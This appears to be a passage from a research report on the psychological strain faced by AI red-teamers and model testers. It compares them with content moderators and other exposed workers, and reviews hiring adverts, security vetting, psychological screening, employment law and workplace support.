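Spence and colleagues (2024), in *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing*, surveyed moderators recruited through professional networks and social media. Of the 213 people who started the survey, 167 finished it. It included the CORE-10, a set of ten questions about anxiety, depression, trauma, physical problems, daily functioning and risk of self-harm over the past week. Of the 188 people who completed the CORE-10, 34.6% had moderate to severe distress and 6.9% scored in the healthy range.

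In this survey, 93.1% of moderators scored outside the healthy range, a group that includes people with low or mild distress. Pendse and colleagues wrongly cite the figure as the share with moderate to severe distress. About 40% of the sample scored outside the healthy range but no higher than 11, the cutoff between clinical and non-clinical groups.

The survey had no defined population, so badly affected moderators may have been more likely to answer. Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, reduced this problem by surveying moderators at a single entertainment company, where 160 of about 200 replied. The share with moderate to severe distress was lower, at 24.4%, and a third scored 13 or more, a level associated with clinical depression. The average score was 10.7, compared with 4.7 in a study of the general population. But most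 of the company's moderators worked in Asia, and their average age was about 30, so the comparison is rough.

Both surveys found more distress and more secondary trauma among moderators who saw distressing content every day. At the company, daily viewers scored 4.7 points higher on the CORE-10 than colleagues who saw such content less than monthly or never, and 4.5 points higher than those who saw it weekly or monthly. The two less exposed groups therefore barely differed. If each exposure added a little damage, we would expect scores to rise more gradually with exposure, and the margins of error are wide enough that the true rise could be gradual.

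Many moderators coped with daily exposure. By Spence and DeMarco's figures, 16 of the 46 daily viewers had healthy or low scores, compared with 75 of the other 114 moderators. The direction of cause is also uncertain, because moderators reported how often they saw something distressing. Someone already depressed may find more of the same material upsetting and so report more exposure.

In the first survey, the link between exposure and distress was no longer statistically significant once Spence and colleagues controlled for supportive coworkers, feedback about the value of the work, and guilt about taking breaks. They concluded that a good workplace protects moderators from the effects of the content. But the moderators with the most exposure may also have tended to have the worst employers. To tell these explanations apart, the researchers would have to check whether daily exposure does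 less harm in well-run workplaces than in badly run ones.

### Questionnaires and clinical interviews

Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *I've Seen Enough*, assessed 19 moderators in the Seattle area with questionnaires and clinical interviews. Five of them (26.3%) scored above the questionnaire's cut-off for probable PTSD. In the interviews, only one met the criteria for current PTSD, though with so few people the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to 26%.

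The researchers also gave the questionnaire to 166 moderators recruited through contractors in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines, and 25.9% of them scored above the cut-off. Among the 90 whose answers indicated a qualifying trauma, the rate was 47.8%. Gauthier and colleagues compare such rates with estimates of 0.2% to 8.4% for PTSD in the general population. Both questionnaire rates are above that range, but the interview rate of 5.3% in Seattle falls within it.

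The Seattle study compared the moderators with 26 data labellers and technical support workers who had similar pay, education and hours. None of the comparison group had PTSD according to the interviews, but 15.4% scored above the cut-off on the questionnaire, which suggests that the questionnaire also picks up other kinds of distress. Interviewers rated the moderators' PTSD symptoms as much more severe on average, but part of this gap arises because they rated symptoms only in people whose experiences counted as trauma. This included all 19 moderators but only one person in the comparison group.

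Depression and related illnesses allow a better comparison because everyone in both groups could qualify for a diagnosis. Three moderators had a current mood disorder, compared with nobody in the other group. If three cases were scattered at random among the 45 people, all three would fall among the moderators about 7% of the time. More moderators also had a history of major depression (11 of 19, against 7 of 26). The study did not assess anyone before the moderators started the job, so some of them may have become depressed earlier.

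Daily hours of exposure did not predict symptoms in either sample. Most participants spent about four hours a day or less on distressing material, and Gauthier and colleagues suspect that this range was too narrow to reveal an effect. Their result is therefore compatible with the surveys by Spence and colleagues, which compared daily exposure with exposure less than once a month. It also fits the AURA study of content workers, where hours varied much more and people with longer hours slept worse.

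Negative thoughts about oneself and the world best predicted symptoms, including symptoms three months later. This is relevant to testers because the moral injury explanation also depends on how people judge themselves. But such thoughts are part of depression, so people who have more of them would be expected to score higher on a depression questionnaire.

### The Facebook settlement and the Kenyan diagnoses

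Court cases have brought moderators' distress to public attention. Selena Scola moderated content for Facebook for nine months and sued the company in 2018, saying she had developed PTSD from reviewing scenes of rape, suicide and murder. In 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle the case, which covered 11,250 current and former moderators, according to Gizmodo. A California court gave final approval in July 2021, the plaintiffs announced in *Facebook To Pay $52 Million To Class Of Content Moderators* (PR Newswire, 2021). The settlement also required changes to working conditions.

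Facebook chose to pay rather than continue the case. The settlement does not establish that the work made anyone ill, because the court did not have to decide that question and Facebook denied wrongdoing, according to the settlement firm Simpluris. The lawsuit news site Top Class Actions explains that every moderator could receive $1,000 without a diagnosis, while further payments, up to a total of $50,000, required one. The number of people covered therefore does not show how many were ill. The number of successful claims for further payment would be more informative, although moderators who suspected they were ill also had a financial reason to see a doctor.

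A court ruling on the cause of an illness is stronger evidence than a settlement. Spence and DeMarco cite a case in which a Spanish court ruled that a moderator's mental health condition was due to work. The medical literature also includes individual cases. For example, *Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation* (Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues, 2024) describes a moderator with PTSD. The ruling and the medical cases are evidence that the job can make a person ill, but they don't show how often it does.

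Former Facebook moderators in Kenya are suing Meta, Facebook's parent company, and Samasource Kenya, the contractor that employed them. Stockwell (2024), in *Facebook inflicted 'lifelong trauma' on Kenyan content moderators, campaigners say*, reports that 144 of the 185 claimants volunteered for psychological assessment. Ian Kanyanya, head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital, classed 81% of the 144 as having severe PTSD.

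Self-selection among the claimants cannot explain all of this. If the diagnoses are right, about 63% of all the claimants would have severe PTSD even if none of the 41 who did not attend was ill. Kanyanya also said, in an affidavit quoted by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, that many of the people he examined were still in a precarious emotional state about a year after they stopped moderating.

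But people who join a lawsuit over trauma are more likely to be traumatised than colleagues who do not. Even honest claimants have a reason to emphasise their symptoms, and psychiatrists depend heavily on what patients tell them. The moderators had also lost their jobs during a dispute over pay and conditions, which could cause distress on its own. Meta would not comment on the medical reports because of the lawsuit, but said its contracts set expectations about counselling, training and pay, and that moderators could blur graphic content.

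The reports are good evidence that many of these particular people were seriously ill, but weak evidence about moderators in general, and even weaker evidence about a salaried engineer testing a model in London. The figures also differ too much, from 81% in Nairobi to one person out of 19 in Seattle, to give a single rate for moderators that could be applied to AI testers.

### People who view child abuse images

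Some police officers spend their careers examining images of child sexual abuse to identify victims and offenders. Hotline analysts assess reports from the public to get illegal images taken down. Police units and hotlines often screen applicants and offer counselling, which many outsourced moderators do not get. If content alone determined the harm, these officers and analysts should be among the most distressed.

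The available comparison suggests that content moderators fare worse than police who handle similar material. Spence and colleagues cite a study in which a quarter of such police scored in the clinical range for depression and anxiety. In their own survey, 47.6% of moderators had scores associated with clinical depression. The gap is much smaller at the company that Spence and DeMarco studied, where the figure was 34%. Different questionnaires and cut-offs could account for some of the remaining gap.

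Selection and support may explain the lower rate among police, but Spence and colleagues suggest that moderators see far more potentially traumatic content. Officers can also see their work lead to an arrest or a child's rescue, while moderators rarely learn what their decisions achieved. Some officers may hide symptoms for fear of losing their post, and those who cannot bear the work may transfer out.

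The comparison gives AI employers some reason to hope that careful selection and good support help, though it cannot separate their effects. But a quarter is still a large share, so even a screened group with a clear purpose can include many people who are struggling.

### Soldiers who killed and slaughterhouse workers

Pendse and colleagues argue that taking part is worse than watching, based mainly on several studies of US veterans. Veterans who had killed in war had more PTSD symptoms than other veterans, even after the researchers adjusted for exposure to violence. The adjustment matters because soldiers who kill have usually also seen more violence, which could otherwise explain all the extra symptoms.

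Even so, it is difficult to adjust fully for combat exposure. Two soldiers may both report being under fire when only one was close enough to the enemy to kill and to expect to die. That soldier's symptoms could come from fear as well as from killing, and testers at a screen do not face this kind of danger.

Pendse and colleagues also cite research that found trauma symptoms, intrusive thoughts, and raised rates of depression and anxiety in slaughterhouse workers. These workers are a useful comparison because they kill outside war. But many of their jobs are also badly paid, exhausting and dangerous, which could contribute to the symptoms. The best test of whether killing causes the harm would be to compare workers who kill the animals with those who cut or pack the meat in the same building for similar pay.

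Undercover police may be a closer match for a red-teamer who plays a character. They pretend to be criminals, sometimes for months, and may break rules for a greater good. Gillespie and colleagues point to the "loss of self" that sometimes affects them. However, unlike a red-teamer, who can stop playing an extremist by closing the window, undercover officers deceive real people and risk violence if they are discovered.

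### How the jobs compare

The entries in this table describe typical arrangements, and individual employers differ.

| Job | Type of exposure | Role | Victims | Control over pace | Employment | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content moderator | Images, video and text in large volumes | Mostly passive | Usually real | Often low, with queues and quotas | Often outsourced | Often high |
| Police or hotline analyst | Child abuse images and video | Mostly passive | Real children | Depends on caseload | Usually an employee | High |
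| Soldier who killed | Violence in person, with danger to self | Active | Real people | Very low in combat | Military service | Varies |
| Slaughterhouse worker | Killing animals in person | Active | Real animals | Low on a production line | Often low-paid | Usually low |
| AI red-teamer | Mostly text, sometimes images or audio | Active, through writing and role-play | Usually none | From high to low | Employee, contractor, crowd worker or volunteer | Often high |
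| AI tester who watches agents | Logs and dangerous technical results | Mostly passive | Usually none, but escapes can affect real systems | Depends on deadlines | Usually an employee | Often high |

### What carries over to AI testing

The findings on repeated exposure apply best to people who test for hate speech or violence day after day. At the entertainment company, 77% of moderators encountered hate speech, which red teams also commonly test for. Their exposure may differ, though, because moderators often have only 10 to 30 seconds to judge an item and may judge thousands in a shift, while a red-teamer can spend an hour on one conversation. The moderator studies do not show whether it is worse to see many items briefly or to think about fewer for longer.

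Text is probably easier to bear than video for most people, since it has no screams and the reader can skim or look away. But this may help people with vivid imaginations less. Gauthier and colleagues found that, among the international moderators with a qualifying trauma, those who tended to think in mental pictures had worse PTSD symptoms. They did not find this in the smaller American sample, and neither result was specifically about text. Some testers also work on models that generate images and video, so they don't have this advantage.

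Findings from work involving real victims apply poorly to red-teamers, who usually have no such victim to think about. A moderator who watches a child being abused knows that the child exists, and an analyst may see the same child again in another case. The virtual version of Milgram's experiment measured only brief stress, and the studies of veterans measured symptoms long after real deaths, so neither shows that pretending to hurt someone causes lasting illness.

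The research on veterans gives some reason to think that doing something terrible can add to the harm of seeing it, but it doesn't show how much writing a racist prompt adds to the harm of reading the answer. Passive work can also damage people's view of themselves. Pendse and colleagues cite moderators who had created none of the material but came to feel that being able to do the job meant something was wrong with them. If testers report similar feelings, writing the prompts may not be the cause.

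Good pay and free choice make it reasonable to expect less distress in many testers, but they do not guarantee it. In Gauthier and colleagues' study, 58% of the Seattle moderators earned at least $90,000 a year, while 79% of the international moderators earned $30,000 or less. Yet the two groups had almost the same rate of probable PTSD on the questionnaire, and their rates of probable depression were 42% and 48%. The Seattle sample is too small to show that pay makes no difference, and $90,000 buys less in Seattle than in Manila. People can also freely choose a job without knowing how it will feel after six months.

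Not every tester has these advantages. Gillespie and colleagues describe companies trying to move red teaming to outside contractors, often overseas, as social media companies did with moderation. A contractor grading abusive answers against a quota has more in common with a moderator in Nairobi than with a researcher at the AI Security Institute. For such contractors, the moderator studies are probably the best available guide, especially the finding that people who feel bad about taking breaks are more distressed.

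An ordinary job can also be harder on people than one with a worse reputation. At the entertainment company, half of the 89 moderators who had previously worked in customer support thought their well-being had improved after the move. The company's wellbeing service for moderators may explain some of this, and anyone who hated moderating may have left. Still, a tester's distress should be compared with what the same person would feel in another job they could realistically have, such as customer support.

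Secrecy is one of the most relevant similarities between content moderation and AI testing. The Standard's *The human cost of keeping social media clean* mentions confidentiality agreements among the documents from Meta's outsourced operations in Kenya, and testers of unreleased models often sign such agreements too. In the international sample, moderators who had discussed their job with fewer people had more severe depression and, among those with a qualifying trauma, more severe PTSD. Not talking about the job may worsen distress, but distressed people may also withdraw and talk less. The American sample did not show this pattern.

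Comparable jobs provide little evidence about the fear that staff at the AI Security Institute reportedly feel. A moderator who removes a violent video has dealt with at least one copy of it, and a slaughterhouse worker does not expect the animals to become more dangerous over time. A tester who finds that a model can break into a secure network may worry about people who have not been hurt yet, and about what more capable models could do.

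## How testers are hired and screened

Police units that examine images of child abuse often screen applicants for their ability to cope with the work. AI employers' job adverts focus on technical skill, and most don't mention strain. Adverts are limited evidence of how a company hires, because managers may describe the unpleasant parts of the job at interview or run unadvertised checks. But applicants may have only the advert to help them decide whether to apply.

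### What the adverts ask for

In its advert *Misuse Red Team*, which closed on 30 September 2026, the AI Security Institute offered most recruits between £65,000 and £145,000. It looked for hands-on experience with language models, publications at leading machine-learning conferences and the ability to write clean research code. Candidates could expect up to six stages, including a technical assessment, a behavioural interview and a final interview with senior leaders.

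The advert does not mention disturbing material or stress, although it was still open when the Financial Times reported that staff at the institute were on sick leave with stress. It asks for "a sense of mission, urgency, responsibility for success". Those qualities probably help a tester, but hiring for them could worsen the stressful culture that a former employee described.

In its advert for a *Biosafety Red Teaming Specialist*, OpenAI asks for at least eight years of technical experience in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and for someone "resilient and thoughtful when engaging with sensitive, high-stakes material". OpenAI does not explain what it means by resilient or how it will judge this. An interviewer could easily mistake a calm manner, or even numbness, for resilience. In its advert for a cybersecurity tester, *Red Team Specialist*, OpenAI asks for "an attacker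 mindset" but does not mention resilience.

Anthropic published two job adverts on the same day in July 2026. *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Child Safety* (2026) is for a job dealing with customers who misuse Anthropic's products, not for testing. It warns that the analyst will regularly see sexual content involving minors, promises wellness support, and tells candidates to consider this carefully before applying. *Red Team Engineer, Safeguards* (2026) has no such warning. This may be reasonable, since the engineer will look for things like payment fraud and ways to manipulate accounts, which are unlikely to be distressing.

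Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which studies the most dangerous things models can do, wants engineers who are comfortable with projects that need "discretion and integrity" (*Research Engineer, Frontier Red Team (Autonomy)*). The salary is $320,000 to $850,000.

Google DeepMind's job listing *Red Teaming Lead, Responsibility* opens with a warning that the job may involve "graphic, controversial, and/or upsetting topics or content". The lead will test models for help with weapons and hacking, and for their effects on users' emotions and relationships. A listing for an analyst of misuse data in Indeed's *Deepmind jobs in London* has almost the same warning. The company therefore seems to use standard wording, which doesn't specify what might upset applicants or how often.

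METR's *Careers* lists coding tests, take-home tasks, interviews and an in-person work trial of about two days as parts of its hiring process. METR pays candidates for the tests and the trial. A general call for applicants on its job board (METR, 2026) describes a trial of one to four weeks as ideal. The board also has an advert for an engineer to run the computer systems that METR's tests depend on.

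| Job | Main skill or experience | Warning about content | Vetting mentioned | Resilience mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute, misuse red team | Language-model research and coding | No | Criminal record check and security clearance | No |
| OpenAI, biosafety red team | Eight years in weapons-related science | Only "sensitive, high-stakes material" | Background check | Yes |
| OpenAI, cyber red team | Hacking or model evaluation | No | Background check | No |
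| Anthropic, red team engineer | Security testing, with public evidence of it | No | No | No |
| Anthropic, Frontier Red Team | Software and AI agents | No | No | No |
| Google DeepMind, red teaming lead | Running red teaming or similar tests | Yes | Background check | No |
| METR, test infrastructure engineer | Eight years in cloud computing | No | No | No |

The frankest public comment about strain concerned a manager's job. In December 2025, OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness, at $555,000 a year plus equity, to reduce harms such as damage to users' mental health. "This will be a stressful job," Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote on X, adding that the new head would face difficult work immediately (Fortune (2025)). According to Gizmodo's *‘This Will Be a Stressful Job’*, the new head would "expand, strengthen, and guide" an existing programme, and would presumably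 spend more time managing tests than reading what models wrote. A junior tester could not learn from Altman's warning whether the job involves long hours, frightening results or racist abuse.

### Contract work and interviews run by an AI

Mercor recruits contractors to train and test AI models for other companies. One July 2026 listing, *AI Safety Red Teamer*, offers $70 to $84 an hour for designing prompts that make models misbehave. Applicants need a degree and at least five years' experience in a field such as AI safety, investigative journalism or life sciences. They work from home as independent contractors, and their projects can end early. The listing mentions biosecurity, fraud and political content, but contains no warning that any of this material may be upsetting.

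An earlier Mercor advert, *AI Red-Teamer Adversarial AI Testing*, reposted on another jobs site, gives applicants much more information. All the work is text, the more sensitive projects are optional, and Mercor promises to tell people the topics before they see any content. The advert also mentions wellness resources. Mercor treats a background in psychology, acting or writing as an advantage, which is close to the profile of a conversational AI specialist. METR has also advertised for a "Model Interaction Contractor", which sounds like a similar job.

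An AI interviews Mercor's applicants. Each applicant answers questions about the role on camera for about 20 minutes, and the AI produces a transcript and an evaluation. Mercor's *FAQ* calls the AI interview the "standard and only method for screening candidates". Applicants can retake it up to three times, though hiring managers can see how often they did. Mercor staff then review the interview, according to Fortune (2026).

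The Turkish news site bianet reports that the interviewer also analyses speech patterns, including pace and filler words. If so, applicants who are nervous or speaking a second language might score badly for reasons that have little to do with their ability to test AI by text. People with doctorates have complained online that they did not understand why Mercor rejected them and hired others. These complaints are weak evidence that the interview is arbitrary, because rejected applicants rarely know how good their competitors were.

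According to bianet, Mercor claims to accept only 1% to 2% of applicants. Such a low rate doesn't show that Mercor picks the right people, since choosing at random could produce the same rate. The figure also covers Mercor's whole pool, which includes bankers, astronomers and football commentators, so the rate for red-teamers could be quite different.

In a recruitment notice, Mercor also claims to be training models that predict job performance better than a human can. To test this, Mercor could hire people with both low and high interview scores, then have their work graded by reviewers who don't know the scores. If it hired only high scorers, it couldn't tell how well the others would have done.

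A short interview might show whether someone can explain how they would attack a model, but it seems much less likely to show whether they will keep a secret or how they will sleep after three months of reading abusive material.

### Skill, trustworthiness and the ability to bear the work

An employer needs testers who can find flaws, won't misuse or leak what they see, and can do the work without becoming ill. These qualities do not always go together. A hacker with a long record of breaking into systems may be a brilliant tester but difficult to clear for secret work. A discreet civil servant may struggle to think of good attacks. The work may still make someone ill even if they are both skilled and honest.

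Skill is the easiest of these to test, because candidates can demonstrate it. *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) combined decades of research on how well hiring methods predict job performance in many occupations. Structured interviews, in which employers ask every candidate the same questions, had an average correlation of 0.42 with later performance. The correlation was 0.40 for tests of job knowledge and 0.33 for work samples, in which candidates do a piece of the job. Even structured interviews account for only about 18% of the variation in performance, so employers who use them will still hire some poor testers.

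There is a little more reason to test subject knowledge when hiring people to check AI agents, because programming skill seemed to matter more than experience with agents in the experiment on hidden defects. An employer hiring someone to read agents' logs should perhaps test them on a log with a known fault, and give less weight to how many hours they have spent with chatbots.

### Security vetting

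Trustworthiness is harder to test, because a dishonest candidate will try to look honest. British government employers use an established system of checks. The basic one, the baseline personnel security standard, covers identity, recent employment, the right to work and unspent criminal convictions. The AI Security Institute requires it for every recruit, along with a criminal record check. It also strongly prefers people who are eligible for a counter-terrorist check, and some of its jobs need a higher clearance.

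For a counter-terrorist check, the candidate also fills in a security questionnaire, and officials search criminal records and the records of MI5, the domestic security service. They look mainly for links to terrorism or ways a terrorist group could pressure the person. The next level, called a security check, adds a credit check because someone with heavy debts may be easier to bribe.

Developed vetting is the most intrusive of the usual levels of UK security clearance. An officer reviews the candidate's finances, interviews them at length about their private life, and talks to people who know them. Questions can cover relationships, drinking, drugs and mental health. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute for data science and AI, has required candidates for at least one technical job to be eligible for developed vetting.

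Vetting makes sense for people who work with unreleased models, especially when the usual safeguards are off. A tester with criminal contacts could pass on a working attack before the developer fixed it. But vetting officers do not test whether a candidate can resist a persuasive model, and in experiments models have shifted people's political views within minutes. Officers also cannot see records from some countries, so candidates usually need to have lived in Britain for several years. This could exclude some of the best specialists, many of whom have moved between countries for work.

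### Nuclear weapons, power plants and dangerous pathogens

A personnel reliability programme assesses people before they get access to something dangerous and keeps assessing them for as long as they have that access. The US Department of Defense runs one for people who work with nuclear weapons. The Department of Energy, which builds and maintains the warheads, has a similar scheme called the Human Reliability Program.

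Under the Energy Department's rules, a worker needs a high-level security clearance, a medical examination, and a psychological evaluation that includes a written test and an interview. The rules also require random drug and alcohol tests. Workers are reviewed again every year because someone who was reliable when first screened may later start drinking heavily. They must report troubling behaviour, including their own, and managers can remove someone from sensitive work immediately while they investigate a concern.

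Anyone who wants to enter the protected parts of an American civilian nuclear plant without an escort must first pass a background investigation and a psychological assessment. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires a standardised test that can detect serious disturbances of personality or mental health. A psychiatrist or psychologist must then interview candidates whose scores cross a preset threshold. After that, supervisors and colleagues watch for behaviour that might make the person a danger to the plant.

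The assessment is meant to identify workers who might endanger the plant, and it isn't designed to keep workers from being harmed by the job. An honest, stable person could pass and still be worn out by night shifts. An AI company that copied the test could not assume that the people who passed could read violent material safely.

The US government also regulates access to dangerous pathogens. The FBI checks everyone who will handle the microbes and toxins on an official list, and the law bars several groups, including people with serious criminal convictions. For the most dangerous agents, such as Ebola and anthrax, a laboratory must also assess a scientist's suitability before granting access and keep assessing it afterwards. The laboratory has some freedom to decide how, and the regulations do not require a psychological test in every case.

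The looser arrangement at pathogen laboratories may suit AI testing better than the nuclear one. Like AI institutes, these laboratories employ scientists who publish, change jobs and work with foreign colleagues. The nuclear programmes developed around military bases and guarded sites, where managers have more control over people's lives. A red-teamer who works from home is harder to observe, and colleagues may know them only through a chat channel.

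It is hard to show that any of these schemes prevents sabotage, because sabotage by insiders is so rare. A laboratory might go 50 years without an attack whether or not its assessments worked. Governments accept the cost because a single failure could be disastrous. That argument may apply to an AI tester who can copy a model or switch off its safeguards against hacking, but it hardly applies to a contractor who checks a finished chatbot for sexist jokes.

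AI employers are known to use only the more ordinary features of these programmes. OpenAI and Google DeepMind run background checks, and the AI Security Institute uses British government vetting. None of their adverts mentions psychological testing, random drug tests or a duty to report on colleagues, though companies may use some of these measures without disclosing them.

Anthropic appears to screen candidates partly through a behavioural interview. People who have gone through it told The Information that it counts for more than at other firms and focuses more on ethics. A recruiter told one engineer that few applicants get through it unscathed. The interview could identify candidates who have never thought about what a dangerous model might do. But clever candidates can learn which answers the company likes. The interview could also favour people who share the company's view of the risks,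 and a good red team needs some people who don't.

### Whether screening can predict illness

An employer worried about testers' health might want to use a psychological questionnaire to reject applicants who seem vulnerable. This is sensible only if the questionnaire has good predictive validity, meaning that scores at selection forecast later performance or health.

Military research gives little reason to expect that screening will predict which testers become ill. In *Mental health screening in armed forces before the Iraq war and prevention of subsequent psychological morbidity*, Rona, Hooper and colleagues (2006) used questionnaires that members of the British armed forces had completed before the 2003 war. They contacted the same people afterwards to see whether the earlier answers would have identified those who became ill. They concluded that screening for common psychological disorders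 before deployment would not have reduced later illness or predicted PTSD.

One reason is that people's later experiences matter as much as their personal traits. A soldier's health after a war depends partly on what happens during it, which nobody can measure in advance. A tester's health may likewise depend on whether they have a good manager, spend a month on abusive content or test a frightening new model.

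Emergency services also struggle to predict which recruits will develop mental health problems. *A systematic review of the usefulness of pre-employment and pre-duty screening in predicting mental health outcomes amongst emergency workers* (Marshall, Milligan-Saville et al., 2017) examined studies that assessed recruits such as police officers and firefighters and then followed them. Ordinary measures of personality and past mental health had limited value. Measures of how people respond to stress, such as bodily reactions to simulated trauma, looked more promising, but the evidence was not strong enough to rely on them in hiring.

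These results do not fully apply to AI testers, who rarely face physical danger. Testers' distress might be easier to predict, because an employer can control what they read much better than an army can control a battle. It might also be harder to predict, because its causes range from guilt over a role to fear for the future of humanity. An employer would need evidence from testers before rejecting applicants based on a score.

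### A worked example

Suppose 200 people apply for testing jobs, and 20 of them would fall ill if hired. The employer uses a questionnaire that correctly flags 70% of the people who would fall ill (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 70% of those who would stay well (its specificity). Both percentages are invented, and they are generous given the research on soldiers and emergency workers.

| | Would fall ill | Would stay well | Total |
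|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 14 | 54 | 68 |
| Passed | 6 | 126 | 132 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

Of the 68 people the questionnaire flags, only 14 (21%) would have fallen ill. It also passes six people who would fall ill, and their managers may watch them less carefully because they passed.

The share of flagged people who would fall ill is sp ÷ [sp + (1 − c)(1 − p)], where s is sensitivity, c is specificity and p is the share of all applicants who would fall ill. If only 2% of applicants would fall ill, fewer than one in 20 of the people flagged by the same questionnaire would, because false alarms among the many healthy applicants would far outnumber the correct flags. If 30% of applicants would fall ill, about half of those flagged would.

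The questionnaire still lowers the share of recruits who can be expected to fall ill. An employer that hired at random from all 200 applicants would expect 10% of its recruits to fall ill, compared with 4.5% if it hired only from those who passed. For teams of ten, that means about one case per team without screening and one in every two teams with it. This benefit justifies screening if the employer has plenty of good applicants, but not if the 54 healthy people it rejected include the only biologist who understands a particular virus.

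The calculation also assumes that the job would make all 20 people ill, but some of them might have become depressed in any job. Rejecting them would lower the employer's sickness figures, but it would not protect these people from depression and would leave them out of work.

### The law on health questions

In the United States, the Americans with Disabilities Act limits what most employers can ask applicants about their health. Before making a job offer, an employer may not ask about disabilities or require a medical examination, but it can describe the tasks and ask whether the applicant can do them. After making a conditional offer, it can ask about health if it asks everyone entering the same kind of job. If it then withdraws an offer because of a disability, it must be able to show that the reason is related to the job and necessary for the business.

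A psychological test may count as a medical examination. In *Karraker v. Rent-A-Center* (2005), a federal appeals court ruled that a widely used personality questionnaire was one because it could help reveal mental illness, even though the employer argued that it used the test only to measure traits relevant to management. An AI company therefore could not avoid the legal limits on medical examinations simply by calling a depression test a resilience assessment.

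As a US federal contractor, Anthropic asks applicants to its Frontier Red Team whether they have a disability, and the application form lists depression and PTSD among the examples. Answering is voluntary, and Anthropic promises on the form that nobody who makes hiring decisions will see the answer.

In Britain, the Equality Act 2010 generally bars employers from asking about applicants' health before offering them a job. An employer may ask in order to arrange a fair interview, or to find out whether the applicant can do a task intrinsic to the work. Reading harmful text could be such a task for a red-teamer, but that would not justify asking for a full psychiatric history. The ban does not apply to vetting for national security, so a vetting officer can ask health questions that an ordinary manager cannot.

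US employment laws generally do not protect genuinely independent contractors, so red-teamers who find work through companies such as Mercor could have less protection than salaried colleagues. Their rights depend on the country and the actual terms of their work.

### Hiding symptoms and losing good testers

Even where the questions are legal, applicants who want the job have a reason not to answer honestly. *Importance of anonymity to encourage honest reporting in mental health screening after combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) compared American soldiers' answers on a routine screening form with their answers on an anonymous one. The soldiers reported depression, PTSD and suicidal thoughts two to four times as often on the anonymous form. Applicants may have even more reason to hide symptoms than these soldiers, who already had jobs.

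In the example of 200 applicants, suppose that half of the 20 who would fall ill learn to answer as healthy people do. The questionnaire would then identify 10 of the 20 instead of 14, and 7.4% of those who passed would fall ill, compared with 4.5% if everyone were honest. It would still reject the same 54 healthy people. Applicants who tell the truth would be the most likely to lose out, even though the employer also wants trustworthy staff.

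Screening could also remove people whose past makes them good at the work. Someone who has recovered from an eating disorder may know how to ask a chatbot for dangerous diet advice without using obvious words. A former content moderator may recognise the coded language of extremists. Some may be at higher risk when a test touches on their own experience, but many would do well if they could choose which tests to take.

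Past illness is also a poor guide to a person's current health. Someone who has had depression and knows the warning signs may ask for help sooner than a colleague who has never been ill. An employer that rejects anyone with a past diagnosis loses that experience and teaches its current staff to keep quiet about their own health.

### Letting candidates judge for themselves

Employers can show candidates the work and let them decide whether to take it, instead of trying to predict who will cope. In a realistic preview, the employer describes the bad parts of a job as well as the good. For a red-teamer, this could include two or three disturbing transcripts with a warning before each, the hours testers spend on such material in a normal week, and an honest account of what happens when a tester advises against a release. Candidates could then withdraw without giving a reason. This is also legally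 safer, because the employer gives information about the job instead of asking about the applicant's health.

Phillips (1998), in *Effects of realistic job previews on multiple organizational outcomes*, combined 40 studies of previews in ordinary jobs and found that they reduced turnover only slightly. Applicants may need the money too much to withdraw after a preview, or assume that they will cope better than everyone else. Someone who reads a few transcripts without trouble can also still react badly after reading hundreds.

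A paid work sample lets the employer learn whether a candidate can do the job and lets the candidate learn what a day of it feels like. During a two-day trial like METR's, the candidate could grade ten transcripts, some with planted flaws, and write up what they found. The sample should include only as much disturbing material as it needs, because most candidates will not get the job. A short trial cannot reveal problems that take months to appear, so managers will still need to check on testers after hiring them.

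Opt-outs let testers avoid material that turns out to be harder on them than expected. Anthropic's early reviewers could skip conversations they didn't want to read, and Mercor's optional projects offer something similar. But testers can opt out freely only if doing so doesn't threaten their income. Contractors told bianet that their pay depended on claiming tasks before others did, and that colleagues feared losing their contracts over one badly rated task. Someone in that position may accept a project about child abuse because the alternative is no work. Employers could offer testers who opt out a different task at the same pay and keep refusals out of performance reviews.

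Opt-outs could also leave gaps in the tests. If everyone on a team refuses to test for sexual violence, the employer would have to hire someone who has knowingly agreed to that work, or use software for more of it. This is a good reason to ask applicants at the start which topics they will test. Employers can learn very little about that from a general promise to be resilient.

### No method has been validated on AI testers

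No published study appears to have tested whether any selection method predicts how well AI testers perform or whether they stay healthy. Good evidence from other occupations supports work samples and structured interviews, so employers can reasonably use them to judge skill. Psychological screening lacks comparable evidence, even for soldiers and emergency workers.

An employer could test a questionnaire by giving it to new recruits, keeping the scores hidden from managers, and comparing the scores with the recruits' health a year later. The main difficulty is that one employer may have too few recruits. Suppose an institute followed 50 recruits and five fell ill. A questionnaire that catches 70% of cases would have about a one in six chance of catching all five, and about the same chance of catching two or fewer. The institute could easily conclude that a mediocre test was perfect or useless.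 Several employers would have to pool their results to get a clear answer.

Skill would be much easier to study, because one tester can produce many results. If each recruit read logs with 20 planted faults during their first few months, even a group of 50 would give the institute 1,000 results for checking whether its interviews had picked observant people.

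## Support at work and whether it helps

Safety specialists try to remove a hazard before they hand out protective equipment, because a guard over a blade protects everyone, including people without gloves. An employer of AI testers can follow the same order by first reducing the disturbing material that testers see, then changing how the job works, then helping people cope with what remains. Counselling comes last because it does not change the material, but a tester who is already ill needs it first.

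Researchers have tried a few of these measures on content moderators and several more on soldiers and accident victims. Apparently nobody has run a controlled trial of any of them on people who test restricted models.

### Reducing exposure

Software that writes attacks and grades the clear cases can keep some disturbing material away from people. But Spence and DeMarco consider AI filters of limited use to content moderators, who still have to look at whatever the filters flag. Pendse and colleagues expect a similar problem in red teaming, where automated attacks may miss content that is rare in the training data and so leave human testers with the most extreme material. Gillespie and colleagues add that automation can hide the people who still do the work and draw money away from supporting them.

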